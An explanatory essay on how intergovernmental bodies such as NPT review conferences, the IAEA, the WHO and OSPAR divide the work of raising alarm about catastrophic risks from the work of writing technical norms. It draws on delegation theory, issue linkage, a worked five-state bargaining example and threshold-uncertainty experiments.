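# How intergovernmental bodies balance raising the profile of catastrophic risks with writing technical norms

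## The two tasks and why differences between member states set them against each other

Intergovernmental bodies are organisations, treaty conferences and recurring forums in which states are the members and make the decisions. Governments give them two tasks on catastrophic risks, which are events or processes that could kill or ruin the lives of very many people across many countries. The first is to get the world's governments to treat a risk as urgent, and the second is to agree on the detailed standards and procedures that reduce it. The same forum often has to do both, and states that could agree on one task may disagree strongly about the other.

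The 2026 review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, is a recent example. It closed on 22 May without an agreed text, largely because the United States and Iran could not agree on a sentence about Iran, as Flatoff and Kimball report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). About two weeks later, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states keep nuclear material out of weapons, were working at Iran's Bushehr power plant. However, the IAEA (2026) told its governing board that it had had no access for almost a year to the Iranian sites attacked in June 2025.

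Writers differ on how bad a risk must be to count as catastrophic. Rhodes and Kemp (2024), in *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, set the threshold at the loss of a tenth or more of the world's population, which excludes nearly everything intergovernmental bodies have dealt with. But the bodies that handle ordinary epidemics and reactor accidents would mostly have to handle far worse ones too, so their habits matter whether the threshold is high or low. Rhodes and Kemp also found no central body with the power to foresee such risks or coordinate the response to them. The work is split among forums with different members and mandates.

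### What each task needs

Agenda-setting means making governments see a risk as important and urgent, through declarations, summits, reports or formal alarms. Political scientists also use the term more narrowly. In *The Concept of International Delegation*, Bradley and Kelley (2008) distinguish a formal power to put proposals before a legislature or block them from reaching it, such as the European Commission's sole right to propose European Union laws, from an informal power to draw attention to an issue. Agenda-setting about catastrophic risks is mostly of the informal kind, and Bradley and Kelley point out that states never deliberately grant that power. A body has it because important people attend and others listen. Agenda-setting therefore needs attention, high-ranking participants and a membership broad enough that the result is seen as the view of the world rather than of a select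 group.

States are reluctant to sign strong declarations, even though declarations take little effort to carry out, because a declaration assigns blame and priority, and opponents can quote it back for decades. Diplomats therefore bargain over how strong the wording will be. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), successive drafts at the 2026 conference dropped or softened language on the urgency of nuclear disarmament and on a promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

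A technical norm is a detailed standard, threshold, measurement method or procedure, binding or not, that sets out what to do about a risk. Writing one takes expertise and time, because a vague norm is no use to the person who has to apply it. An inspector, for example, needs to know which seals to check and what counts as a broken one. The volume of such work is large. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the IAEA verified more than 24,000 seals, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and made nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states.

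Norms also need states that are willing to apply them. *UN Specialized Agencies and Governance for Global Risks*, a chapter on reforming the United Nations, identifies implementation as the agencies' main problem and attributes it to limited budgets, government resistance and a lack of enforcement power. States can still become more willing while diplomacy is going badly. In a statement to the IAEA's board, the EU (2026) congratulated Guinea and Somalia on bringing their inspection agreements into force in 2026, the same year the review conference failed.

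The two tasks first conflict over how many states should take part. Thirty willing states can write a useful safety standard and start applying it among themselves, and others can join later. A declaration by the same thirty carries much less weight, so anyone who wants to draw attention to a risk wants every state to join. But each extra state has its own view of how strong the warning should be and whom it should embarrass. This gap between what different members want from a decision is called preference divergence. If the forum then takes up the safety standard as well, the standard needs the support of states that came to argue about the warning.

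### Kinds of body

The broadest forum is the universal organisation, above all the UN General Assembly, where every member has one vote. Specialist agencies, such as the IAEA and the World Health Organization (WHO), have expert staff and a mandate for one field. They have their own charters and governing bodies, whose members are often not diplomats. Health ministries send the delegates to the WHO's assembly, and environment ministers have their own assembly. *UN Specialized Agencies and Governance for Global Risks* counts this arrangement as a defect, since the same government may take incoherent positions across agencies. But it can make technical norms easier to agree on, because a health ministry may accept a reporting procedure that its foreign ministry would have held back as leverage in a border dispute.

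"Treaty conference" can mean a meeting to draft a new treaty or a standing conference of the parties to an existing one. Bradley and Kelley argue that states delegate nothing when they meet to draft a treaty, because the draft represents only the states that endorse it. A standing conference can hold real authority. The Chemical Weapons Convention's conference, for example, approves guidelines and oversees enforcement. Many standing conferences work by consensus and produce decisions of uncertain legal status. Wiersema (2023), in *The New International Law Makers*, argues that the importance of these decisions lies in how closely they are tied to the parties' existing treaty obligations, and that it is a mistake to ask whether they are free-standing law.

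A leaders' summit, such as the annual meeting of the G7 group of rich democracies, has the highest rank and attracts the most media attention, but it has almost no institution behind it. The leaders have granted the group no authority in advance, so a summit involves at most a minimal delegation by Bradley and Kelley's definition. Others must write the details afterwards and check whether anyone follows them.

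At the other end, states ask scientific panels to gather evidence and give advice. The advice binds nobody, although a panel's mandate may entitle its reports to be considered in a particular forum. Asteroid warning shows that expert-led work can go well. Rhodes and Kemp describe a system in which scientists at national space agencies and research institutions do most of the detection and planning and report to a UN committee on outer space, which sends recommendations to the General Assembly. They judge the technical side of this system to be reasonably good. It helps that no government would benefit from being hit by an asteroid and that nobody is to blame for one, which is true of few other catastrophic risks.

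### Decision rules

Under a consensus rule, a body adopts a decision only if no member formally objects. Any member can therefore veto a decision, which leaves the status quo in place. The review conferences of the Non-Proliferation Treaty work this way.

States pool their authority when they agree to decide jointly by a vote that no single state can block. The thresholds vary. Bradley and Kelley cite two-thirds for matters of substance in the chemical weapons conference and three-fourths for binding interpretations of the World Trade Organization's agreements. At the International Monetary Fund, votes are weighted and some amendments need 85 per cent of the voting power, so a member with more than 15 per cent can still block them alone.

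Changing the decision rule can change the outcome of a dispute even when no government changes its position. Less than three weeks after the review conference failed over Iran, the IAEA's Board of Governors, which can decide by majority, adopted a resolution on inspections in Iran (IAEA, 2026). The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) records that France, Germany, Britain and the United States proposed it. Such a resolution does not in itself give inspectors access. States that lose a vote may decline to cooperate, which is the standing weakness of majority rule among sovereign governments.

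An opt-out rule is a compromise between consensus and voting. A technical change binds every party that does not object by a deadline. An objecting state can exempt itself but cannot block the change for others on its own. The rule's effect on inertia may matter more than its legal effect, because a government that isn't paying attention is bound by default, whereas under consensus a new norm needs active support or at least deliberate silence in a meeting.

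### Framework treaties, protocols and annexes

A standard way to spread the two tasks over time is for states to conclude a framework convention first and fill in the specifics later. According to Matz-Lück (2009), in *Framework Conventions as a Regulatory Tool*, the framework contains the regime's objectives, broad commitments for the parties and a general system of governance. The detail goes into protocols, which are further treaties under the framework. States usually ratify each protocol separately, so a state can belong to the framework and stay out of a protocol it dislikes.

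The alternative is to put detailed regulations in annexes to the main treaty, which are often easier to amend. UNFCCC (1996), a background paper for talks under the UN climate convention, contrasts two treaties. The 1979 convention on long-range air pollution in Europe and North America has a protocol for each type of pollutant, whereas the MARPOL convention on pollution from ships puts its detailed rules in annexes. Koivurova and Pölönen describe a further device, in which the treaty creates a plenary body of all the parties and lets it set up subsidiary bodies to develop the regime. Many specialised committees, the expert-level groups that prepare decisions for a political body, are created this way.

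A framework convention is close to a legal form of agenda-setting, because it commits states to the view that a problem exists and sets up a secretariat and a schedule of meetings to address it. Attention to catastrophic risks tends to spike after a disaster and then fade. Under the framework-and-protocol approach, governments can sign general obligations while political will lasts and let specialists work on the details afterwards. *International Health Law in Perspective* (2021), a background paper for The Independent Panel, which reviewed the world's response to COVID-19, recommended this approach for pandemics partly because it could capitalise on political will.

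Postponing detailed rules does not make states want them, so states may never agree on them. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons can be extended to new categories of weapon through additional protocols, as states have done for blinding lasers. But as of 2019, talks on adding lethal autonomous weapons had produced nothing, which Rhodes and Kemp attributed in their survey of the field that year to the great powers' lack of interest.

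### Issue linkage

The opposite strategy is issue linkage, which puts separate questions in one package so that gains on one make up for losses on another. *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* (Carraro and Marchiori, 2004) describes it as countries forcing themselves to negotiate jointly on two issues they could have negotiated separately. The idea goes back to *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations* (Tollison and Willett, 1979). Tollison and Willett observed that most well-known attempts at linkage looked like power plays, in which a country strong in one area tried to extend its bargaining or veto power to other areas. They added a second rationale, drawn from the economics of exchange, that linkage lets states complete more deals that benefit all of them.

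Diplomats argue about this openly. On the last day of the 2026 review conference, after negotiations on the main text had failed, the United States proposed moving the paragraphs on improving the review process into a separate decision. Japan supported this, but China objected to adopting "part of the package", Russia also refused, and the proposal failed. China was in effect defending what *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations* (Conconi and Perroni, 2000) calls a tie-in, a requirement that agreements span several issues. The paper uses a model to compare tie-ins with a world in which countries can make separate agreements on each issue with different partners.

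### Five states, one declaration and one rule

A small example with made-up numbers shows the stakes of the choice. Five states, A to E, must decide how strongly to declare a risk urgent and how strict to make a technical rule about it, each on a scale from 0 to 10. The current declaration is at 4 and the current rule is at 2. Each state *i* has an ideal declaration *dᵢ* and an ideal rule *rᵢ*. Its loss from declaration *d* and rule *r* is the sum of their distances from those ideals, |*d* − *dᵢ*| + |*r* − *rᵢ*|. A state gains from a proposal that reduces its loss.

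The states are far apart on the declaration, with ideal positions ranging from 1 to 9. They nearly agree on the rule, and all of them want something much stricter than what they have.

| State | Ideal declaration | Ideal rule | Gain if only the rule moves, to 5 | Gain if only the declaration moves, to 6 | Gain from both: declaration 6, rule 5 | Gain from both: declaration 8, rule 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
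| A | 1 | 5 | +3 | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| B | 3 | 5 | +3 | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| C | 5 | 5.5 | +3 | 0 | +3 | +1 |
| D | 7 | 6 | +3 | +2 | +5 | +5 |
| E | 9 | 6 | +3 | +2 | +5 | +7 |

If the states consider the rule alone, they all agree to move it from 2 to 5, because the change brings each of them 3 points closer to what it wants. They can't agree to change the declaration alone. It stands at 4, between B's ideal of 3 and C's ideal of 5, so under consensus A and B would block a stronger text, and C, D and E would block a weaker one.

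Now suppose that D and E, who care about raising the alarm, insist on a single package with a declaration of 8 and a rule of 5. State A gains 3 on the rule but loses 4 on the declaration, which moves from 3 to 7 points away from its ideal, so A has a net loss of 1. B has the same net loss. Both veto the package, and neither the rule nor the declaration is adopted, although all five states wanted the rule. A majority vote would have passed the package by 3 to 2, leaving A and B formally committed to a text they had opposed.

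The milder package complicates the case for separating the two tasks. With a declaration of 6 and a rule of 5, every state gains something, including A and B, which would have vetoed the same declaration on its own. Their gain from the rule outweighs their loss from the declaration. The declaration could be as strong as 7 before the two cancelled out, leaving A and B no better or worse off.

But A and B would rather have the rule alone, worth 3 to each of them, than the milder package, worth 1. They will accept the package only if they believe that D and E would otherwise block the rule, even though D and E would each lose 3 points by doing so. If the forum has already sent the rule to a specialist agency that will adopt it anyway, D and E can no longer threaten to block it, and the declaration stays at 4. Separating the two tasks therefore protects the rule but removes the leverage that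 could have produced a stronger declaration.

A could also use its bargaining chip in the other direction, by refusing the rule unless the others accept a weaker declaration. If they believed the threat, A could push the declaration down to 1 before C, D and E stopped gaining. Tollison and Willett saw this kind of power play in most real cases, and it has the same structure as the friendly trade. The rule alone and the milder package both produce total gains of 15 across the five states, so the package only moves benefits from A and B to D and E. Anyone who still prefers the package must think that a stronger declaration has a value that the governments' preferences leave out, for instance to the people the risk threatens. That may well be true, but it has to be weighed against the chance of ending up with nothing.

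Each issue added to the package raises the chance that states will agree on nothing. Carraro and Marchiori note that early writers on linkage stressed its transaction costs. Some issues can prevent any agreement, because any wording on them would harm one state more than the rest of the package would benefit it. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, observes that a single regional issue deadlocked the review conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026, and concludes that these conferences should not focus on regional issues even if they cannot ignore them.

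*Issue Linkage, Credible Delegation, and Policy Cooperation*, a revision of a 1996 paper by Spagnolo, treats this as a design problem in which governments choose how many issues each agreement should cover and which issues to handle themselves or delegate to independent agencies. In the example, the answer depends on where the disagreement lies, as changing one column shows.

### When states disagree about the rule itself

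Suppose the declaration ideals stay the same but the ideal rules are 1, 2, 5, 6 and 6. States A and B now want little or no regulation, perhaps because they host the industry concerned. Moving the rule from 2 to 5 gives C, D and E 3 points each and takes 3 points each from A and B. Smaller steps also fail, because the status quo is B's ideal and B objects to any change. Separating the two tasks does not help here. If the five governments hand the rule to a technical committee that also works by consensus, and instruct their experts to defend the same positions, the experts will reach the same deadlock.

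A majority vote would pass the rule by 3 to 2, but A and B are the states whose behaviour most needs to change. If states could opt out, C, D and E could adopt a rule of 5 while A and B stayed at 2. Whether that is good enough depends on the risk. Pollution falls somewhat if only three states clean up their power stations, but disease can still spread to three states that watch for outbreaks from the two that don't.

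Linkage does no better as long as every state weighs the two scales equally, because no package then helps one state without hurting another. But suppose A and B care twice as much about the declaration as about the rule. A declaration of 3 with a rule of 3.5 then leaves each of the five states half a point better off. This reverses the earlier trade, since the enthusiasts now accept a weaker declaration in return for a stricter rule. The states can make this trade only if they negotiate both questions together, so separating the questions would do harm here.

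The argument so far treats the ideal points as fixed, which is more or less true over a few weeks of negotiation. Over years they can move, and the two tasks can then help each other. When European and North American states signed the air pollution convention of 1979, they agreed little on how serious acid rain was or whether it called for strong regulation. The treaty set up monitoring and scientific research instead of committing states to cut emissions. The results reduced the uncertainty and persuaded governments that they needed to act, and detailed protocols on individual pollutants followed.

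## What delegation to specialists changes, in theory and in studies

Governments that cannot settle a technical question in a political forum often delegate it, giving another body authority to decide, advise, monitor or prepare decisions. That body may be an agency with its own staff or a committee of officials from the member states. Most of the theory concerns agencies, although committees do much of the delegated work.

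Principal-agent theory, which political scientists borrowed from economics, describes delegation as a relationship between a principal who wants something done and an agent who does it. Here the principal is a group of states and the agent is usually an organisation's secretariat. The agent knows more about the work than the principal does and wants somewhat different things, so it can shirk or pursue its own agenda. Hawkins, Lake, Nielson and Tierney applied the theory to international bodies in *Delegation and Agency in International Organizations* (2006). They define delegation as a conditional grant of authority that lets the agent act for the principal, so the principal can limit or revoke it. Bradley and Kelley leave the condition out of their definition because some grants are much harder to revoke than others.

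### Why states delegate and how they keep control

The most obvious reason to delegate is expertise. An agency that handles the same problem year after year for many countries learns things that no single ministry could. Bradley and Kelley give the example of the WHO, which draws on all its members' knowledge when it plans for a new strain of bird flu.

States also delegate to make their promises believable. A government that gives up a weapon wants to know that its rivals have done the same, and each of them has a reason to cheat. An agency that can inspect them all makes cheating riskier, so each promise is more believable. Delegation also reduces the need to renegotiate. No treaty can foresee every new chemical or ship design, but states can give a body the authority to fill the gaps.

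Abbott and Snidal, in *Why States Act through Formal International Organizations* (1998), trace these benefits to centralisation, meaning a stable organisation with administrative support, and to independence, meaning some autonomy, and often neutrality, within a defined sphere. Centralisation mostly saves effort, while independence does more to build trust, because a government may accept findings about its own conduct from a neutral inspector that it would reject from a rival.

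To keep control, states can write a precise mandate that leaves the agent little discretion. The UN Security Council, by contrast, can act on any "threat to the peace", and Bradley and Kelley count this vagueness as one reason its authority is so extensive. Governments also appoint senior staff, demand reports and withhold money, as the United States did in the 1990s when it refused to pay its UN dues until the organisation reformed. They can also leave an arrangement altogether. In the 1960s the United States agreed that the International Court of Justice could hear disputes under a treaty on consular relations, but it withdrew from that agreement in 2005, after the court began to apply the treaty to American death-penalty cases.

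An agent that must ask permission for everything contributes little of its expertise. Political scientists call this tension between competence and control the governor's dilemma. *Specialized Committees of International Organizations an Important Source of Organizational Autonomy* (Giesen, Gehring and colleagues, 2026) describes committees of national officials as a widespread response to it, because they bring in experts without empowering anyone outside the member governments.

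Much also depends on what states delegate. Bradley and Kelley distinguish eight types of authority, which have different drawbacks for the states that grant them.

| Type of authority | Example | Main cost to a member state |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative: amending treaties or issuing binding directives | Binding resolutions of the UN Security Council | Obligations that the state may have opposed |
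| Adjudicative: deciding disputes | The International Court of Justice | Adverse rulings, which in some systems take effect in domestic law |
| Regulatory: filling gaps in existing obligations | Organisations that can amend a treaty's technical annexes | Some loss of decision-making power, especially if changes need no ratification |
| Monitoring and enforcement | Chemical weapons inspections | Intrusion on its territory and possible damage to its reputation |
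| Agenda-setting: formal power over proposals | The International Labour Organization, whose members must put its conventions before their domestic authorities | Pressure to consider laws it did not ask for |
| Research and advice | The science and technology directorate of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries | A platform from which others can influence its domestic debates |
| Policy implementation | World Bank and WHO programmes | Money it could have spent on something else |
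| Redelegation: passing authority on | The WHO hiring charities to work inside a country | A longer chain between the state and the people doing the work |

A single technical norm can involve several of these types of authority. Writing a norm that binds states requires regulatory authority, writing a non-binding one requires research and advice authority, and checking compliance requires monitoring authority. A state may willingly grant one type and refuse another.

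### What the theories predict when preferences diverge

The standard principal-agent prediction is that states give an agent less discretion when its goals differ from theirs. *International Bureaucrats and the Formation of Intergovernmental Organizations* (2012) describes a case that contradicts this prediction. In the early 1990s the WHO, the World Bank and four other organisations ran competing AIDS programmes. Donor countries grew tired of the competing demands for money and in 1993 called for one new body to take over. All six bureaucracies condemned the idea and vowed to thwart it, yet the donors let them design the new body, UNAIDS. The bureaucrats gave their own organisations permanent seats on its board.

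The paper argues that the donors gave the six organisations discretion because they needed the organisations' knowledge, and experts who dislike a project will put little effort into it unless they can shape it. It also finds that international bureaucrats helped design 65 per cent of a random sample of intergovernmental organisations. The ones that states designed alone tended to be political forums that need little expertise.

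In theory, disagreement among the states themselves can discourage them from creating an agency, but it can also give an existing one more freedom. Hawkins and colleagues expect divided states to delegate less. Bradley and Kelley agree that delegation then has greater drawbacks, because an agent is more likely to use its discretion in ways that some member resents. Delegation also burdens some states more than others. On paper, the Dominican Republic accepts the same IAEA restrictions on nuclear weapons as Iran, but it has neither the means nor the wish to build any. However, principal-agent theory also implies that divided members will struggle to agree on reining in an existing agency.

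*The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) assumes that states choose an institution's membership, scope of issues, centralisation of tasks, control over decisions and flexibility to fit the problem they face. Koremenos and colleagues conjecture that states will widen the scope of issues when their interests vary more or when they quarrel over who gets what, since a wider scope allows more trades. They also expect institutions with more members to centralise more tasks and give each state less control. Hooghe and Marks (2014), in *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, note that the Rational Design project's case studies gave little support to the conjectures about the number of members.

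In one theory, quarrelling states widen the agenda, while in another they keep the work in their own hands. Abbott and Snidal's emphasis on neutrality suggests a third response, which is to delegate to an independent inspector, since states that distrust one another have the most use for one. Each prediction may fit a different kind of dispute. If states disagree about who should pay, a package deal can help, as the five-state example showed. If they agree on a rule but suspect each other of breaking it, they need a monitor. If they disagree about whether to have a rule, they have little reason to delegate.

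In the formal model of the 2012 paper on bureaucrats, states similarly cannot delegate if their preferences lie too far apart on opposite sides of the bureaucrats' own, unless some coalition can act without the others. After the 1973 oil shock, for example, a minority of OECD members used the organisation's unanimity rule to block a joint energy policy, so the majority, led by the United States, set up the International Energy Agency without them.

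### How a committee of officials changes the outcome

Giesen and colleagues argue that a committee of national officials will often reach a different result from the political body above it, even if every state has a seat, the committee works by consensus and every official faithfully represents their government. Principal-agent theory explains little about such committees, because the same governments sit on both bodies and so ought to reach the same result in each.

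A narrow mandate rules out issue linkage. Officials on a marine biodiversity committee, for example, cannot offer concessions on tariffs or fishing rights in return for support, so they must find another basis for agreement. A narrow mandate also affects whom governments send. A generalist diplomat will do badly in an argument about deep-sea ecology, so each government has a selfish reason to send a specialist, and that reason grows stronger as others do the same. The committee fills up with people who have similar training and similar ideas of a sound solution.

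Officials still defend their national interests, but because they share these ideas, their colleagues will recognise a proposal that is impracticable or has failed before, and the group is unlikely to adopt it. A government that wants something technically unsound can compromise, change its mind or block agreement. If it blocks, the officials put the disputed words in square brackets and send the text to a higher level with the rest agreed.

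The political body, whose senior members lack the committee's expertise, then receives a nearly finished proposal. They could reopen the text, but a change that helps one government usually hurts another, and reopening it would mean a long negotiation. Giesen and colleagues therefore expect them to accept most proposals, except when the committee has overridden a minority, which will object again in the political body, or when a state feels so strongly that it would rather have no agreement.

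The committee's work can affect even the clauses it failed to settle. If the agreed part of the document implies that one option is sound, governments on the other side have to argue openly for a private interest, and states that care little about the question have a reason to side with the experts. This qualifies the five-state example, in which experts with the same instructions as their ministers reached the same deadlock. They would still deadlock on the disputed clause, but they could settle the rest, and their joint findings might weaken one side's position on it.

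Giesen and colleagues checked how common the conditions this mechanism requires are in 20 organisations with small secretariats or none, half of them in financial regulation and half in environmental protection. As of 2017, these organisations had 26 supreme bodies and 174 permanent committees. More than half of the committees dealt only with scientific or technical matters. Expert-level officials made up more than two-thirds of the committees, independent experts about a tenth, and top-level representatives less than a fifth. Only about a tenth of the committees could take final decisions. The supreme bodies were made up of top-level representatives and usually had a broad or cross-cutting remit. The mechanism could therefore operate in many places, but these figures do not measure how often it changes a decision.

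The paper follows one decision through OSPAR, a commission in which 15 West European states and the European Union protect the north-east Atlantic. In 2016 an OSPAR subcommittee of marine officials began discussing a reserve proposed by BirdLife International, a conservation organisation. Satellite tracking had shown that millions of seabirds use one stretch of open ocean between the Azores and Greenland. The proposed reserve covered about 600,000 square kilometres, larger than France.

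The officials wrote a long scientific assessment, and their parent committee unanimously accepted the science in 2018. They then settled every question about the reserve except whether it should include the seabed. France, Germany, Portugal and the Netherlands wanted to include it. Denmark (with Greenland), Iceland and Norway resisted limits on their ability to exploit it. In 2020 the committee put the clause in brackets to mark it as unresolved and sent it to the body above.

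In 2021 the commission created the reserve without the seabed, as ordinary bargaining theory predicts when the reluctant side has a veto. But it also adopted a statement of intent, with a timetable, to add the seabed, and it added it in 2023 after another scientific review. Giesen and colleagues credit the original assessment, which described how life near the surface depends on the sea floor. All the members had accepted that assessment, so the reluctant states were arguing against their own experts' conclusions.

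This is a plausible reading, but the evidence is limited. The researchers chose the case because it had both the committee work and the surprising outcome, so it is more useful as an illustration of the mechanism than as a test of it. Members can also opt out of OSPAR's binding decisions, which makes it easier for them to give way. The experts did most of the work on the 2021 compromise, but it was completed only because an approaching ministerial meeting brought political attention and put pressure on governments to produce something.

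### What predicts delegation and pooling

Hooghe and Marks compared the formal rules of 72 international organisations as they stood in 2010. They measured delegation by whether the secretariat could take the initiative in nine areas, such as drafting the budget or proposing policy. They measured pooling in six areas by how far members had given up the national veto, whether decisions were binding and whether states had to ratify them. The two scores were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.02. The Andean Community, for example, has a strong secretariat, but its members keep their vetoes. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) makes extensive use of majority voting, but its staff mainly services its committees.

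Hooghe and Marks used regression analysis to test which features of an organisation go with each score. Organisations with more members had more delegation and more pooling, while those with a wider range of policies had more delegation but less pooling. An organisation with one task typically departed from unanimity in three or four of the six areas, while one with 20 policies kept unanimity in all but one. Hooghe and Marks explain this difference by domestic politics, arguing that a government keeps its veto because it cannot foresee what a broad organisation will decide next or which voters it will anger. Their five variables account for about 65 per cent of the variation in pooling but 24 per cent of the variation in delegation.

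A broad forum is the natural place to raise an alarm, but it is also where states are least willing to give up the veto. A single-purpose agency is more likely to decide by majority, so moving a technical norm there can change the voting rule as well as the expertise available. OTIF, an international rail organisation, is an extreme case because it decides mostly by simple majority despite having only 47 members. Hooghe and Marks attribute this to its subject, the coordination of rail standards, where states lose a lot by failing to cooperate and give up little sovereignty by ceding control.

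When Hooghe and Marks added a measure of how much members' preferences differ, it had no effect on either score. This does not settle the conflict between the theories, because the only available measure came from votes in the United Nations, and states that vote differently on the Middle East may still agree on technical matters such as rail timetables. Hooghe and Marks warn that a valid test must wait for better data.

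That study also covers what states wrote down, which may differ from what their agents do. Liu (2026), in *The Scope Expansion of International Organizations*, examined the agents' daily work through 630,500 job postings from 234 organisations between 2007 and 2024. Postings list the tasks and skills an organisation wants, and the people who write them have less reason to impress governments than those who write annual reports. Liu asks whether organisations with no original mandate for climate or AI began to hire for them as these issues became prominent, after the Paris climate process and the release of ChatGPT. The difference-in-differences design compares the change in hiring at organisations whose leading state had made the issue a priority with the change at the other organisations.

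Organisations took up the new issue only when their leading state had made it a priority, and retreated when that state lost interest. US-dominated organisations reduced their focus on climate after Donald Trump won the 2016 election. Liu also interviewed 14 staff members with experience of 11 organisations. Their accounts suggest that senior managers started the expansions because they anticipated what the leading state would want, without waiting for instructions.

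The managers sometimes misjudged what the United States wanted. In 2023 a senior US Treasury official said that the International Monetary Fund should not be the expert on climate, although the Biden administration supported international climate work. The managers have real freedom to act, but they mostly use it to try to please the state they depend on.

Job postings count against the idea that a specialist agency is insulated from politics, though they cannot show whether the new staff wrote useful norms or whether states followed them. An agency may usefully build expertise on a new risk before its members have agreed on anything, but it may also lose that expertise after an election in one country.

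### Threshold experiments: how bad and how close

Specialists measure risks as well as write rules. It is hard to tell from real treaties whether better measurement changes what governments do, because so much else changes at the same time. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) instead used laboratory games in which groups had to cooperate to avoid crossing a catastrophic threshold. Cooperation collapsed when players were unsure where the threshold lay, but uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be made no real difference.

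A follow-up by Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested how sensitive cooperation is to uncertainty about the threshold for avoiding a loss. The players were 500 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, in groups of ten. Each could contribute up to 20 chips to a common pool, ten costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid each group member €0.05, but if the pool fell short of the threshold, each member lost €15. Players also had €20 that they could not spend on chips, so nobody could end up losing their own money. They first announced a non-binding group target and personal pledge, then made their real contributions.

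In the simplest version, everyone knew the threshold was 150 chips. If all ten players gave 15 chips, each received €32.50, compared with €16 if nobody gave anything. In the other versions, a computerised wheel picked the threshold at random from a known range around 150 after the players had contributed.

The width of the range affects whether players have a financial reason to contribute. An expensive chip costs its owner €0.95 net, since €0.05 comes back. If the range is 10 chips wide, each chip within it cuts the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50 to the player who contributes it. If the range is 20 chips wide, the same chip is worth only €0.75, and a selfish player will keep the money. The benefit equals the net cost when the range is 15 ÷ 0.95, or about 15.8, chips wide. In narrower ranges, players who expect the others to contribute will want to do so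 too.

| Threshold | Value of one more chip to the player who gives it | Result for ten groups | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15 if it is the deciding chip | 8 avoided catastrophe | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 avoided it for certain; the other 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | None avoided it | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | None avoided it | 46% |
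| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | None was safe; one cut its risk by 7% | 18% |

The change between the second and third rows is abrupt, although full cooperation would have paid each player almost the same on average in both, €32.25 in the narrower range and €32 in the wider one. The students who failed, however, could each do slightly better by letting someone else pay.

In the model, raising the alarm can still help, because the dividing line depends on the size of the loss. If catastrophe cost €30 instead of €15, the line would move to about 31.6 chips, and cooperation could hold in the 140–160 and 135–165 games. Uncertainty about the loss makes no difference as long as the average loss stays the same. Convincing governments that a catastrophe would be twice as bad as they had thought should therefore help, but giving them a more precise estimate of the same damage should not. These predictions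 rest on the model alone, because the loss in the 2014 experiment was always €15.

Raising alarm also has limits when the threshold is very uncertain. In the 100–200 game, the loss would have to reach €95 before cooperation could hold. Measurement makes the same condition easier to meet by narrowing the range of possible thresholds. Technical norms can also help if they make protection cheaper. If an expensive chip cost €0.80 instead of €1, the 140–160 game would just meet the condition.

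Measurement may not narrow the range of possible climate thresholds enough. Barrett and Dannenberg cite an estimate that the polar ice sheets have tipped in the past at carbon dioxide concentrations between 350 and 550 parts per million, and they add that early warnings of a tipping point may come too late or fail altogether. Barrett told Climate Central that scientists will never reduce this uncertainty to near zero, and Science 2.0 quotes him advising negotiators to turn to trade restrictions or technology standards. Still, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, a later paper on these experiments, reports that groups facing an uncertain threshold cooperate more than groups facing no threshold.

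The games leave out the main difficulty, which is that states want different things. Every player had the same money, faced the same loss and accepted the stated range as true. Governments dispute the range, and some expect to lose much less than others. States also deal with each other for decades and can punish those who cheat, whereas the students played the real game once, anonymously and for small sums. The experiment is good evidence that threshold uncertainty can destroy cooperation even among people with identical interests, but it cannot show how wide a range real governments would tolerate.

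### Whether delegation hides political choices

The case for delegation assumes that technical questions can be separated from political ones. Louis and Maertens challenge this in *Why International Organizations Hate Politics* (2021). They argue that international organisations habitually present their work as neutral and technical, through appeals to expertise and everyday professional routines, while remaining deeply involved in politics. A safety threshold, for example, determines how much risk some people will bear so that others can save money. Scientists can estimate the risk but cannot measure how much of it is fair. If experts only announce a number, the people who live with the risk may never learn that setting it involved a political choice.

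The strongest reply to this critique is the practice of bracketing. Committee officials who disagree can mark the disputed words and send them to politicians, rather than bury the disagreement in technical language. In the OSPAR case, the commission received the seabed question as one clearly worded choice, and the record showed which governments stood on each side. In a large political negotiation, the same choice might have been hidden in a package deal. The political body also keeps the final decision, so delegation to a committee takes less away from elected governments than the critique suggests.

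However, only people in the room can ask for disputed text to be put in brackets. A poor country that cannot spare a marine biologist may find that others have settled the matter, and so may people whose own government does not care about them. The committee mechanism also works partly by making one side look selfish. The science in the OSPAR case showed that the seabed matters to seabirds, but it could not show that seabirds matter more than minerals. States still had to make that judgement, and the committee's work made one answer harder to defend. The objection is weaker where all members send capable officials who can bracket what they dispute, and stronger where an agency's own staff write the norm or an opt-out rule counts a government's silence as consent.

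## Nuclear weapons: treaty review conferences and IAEA inspections

In nuclear arms control, separate bodies have mostly handled raising the profile of the risks and writing technical norms since the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. The treaty's parties, now 191 states, meet about every five years to review how it is working, and they adopt texts only by consensus. The IAEA carries out inspections, and its Board of Governors, which has 35 member states, makes most decisions by a simple majority of those voting.

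Under the treaty, the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) promise to pursue disarmament. Every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. *A Broken Bargain*, an analysis of the 2026 review conference by the think tank BASIC, argues that this bargain is under strain because states increasingly interpret these obligations as separate.

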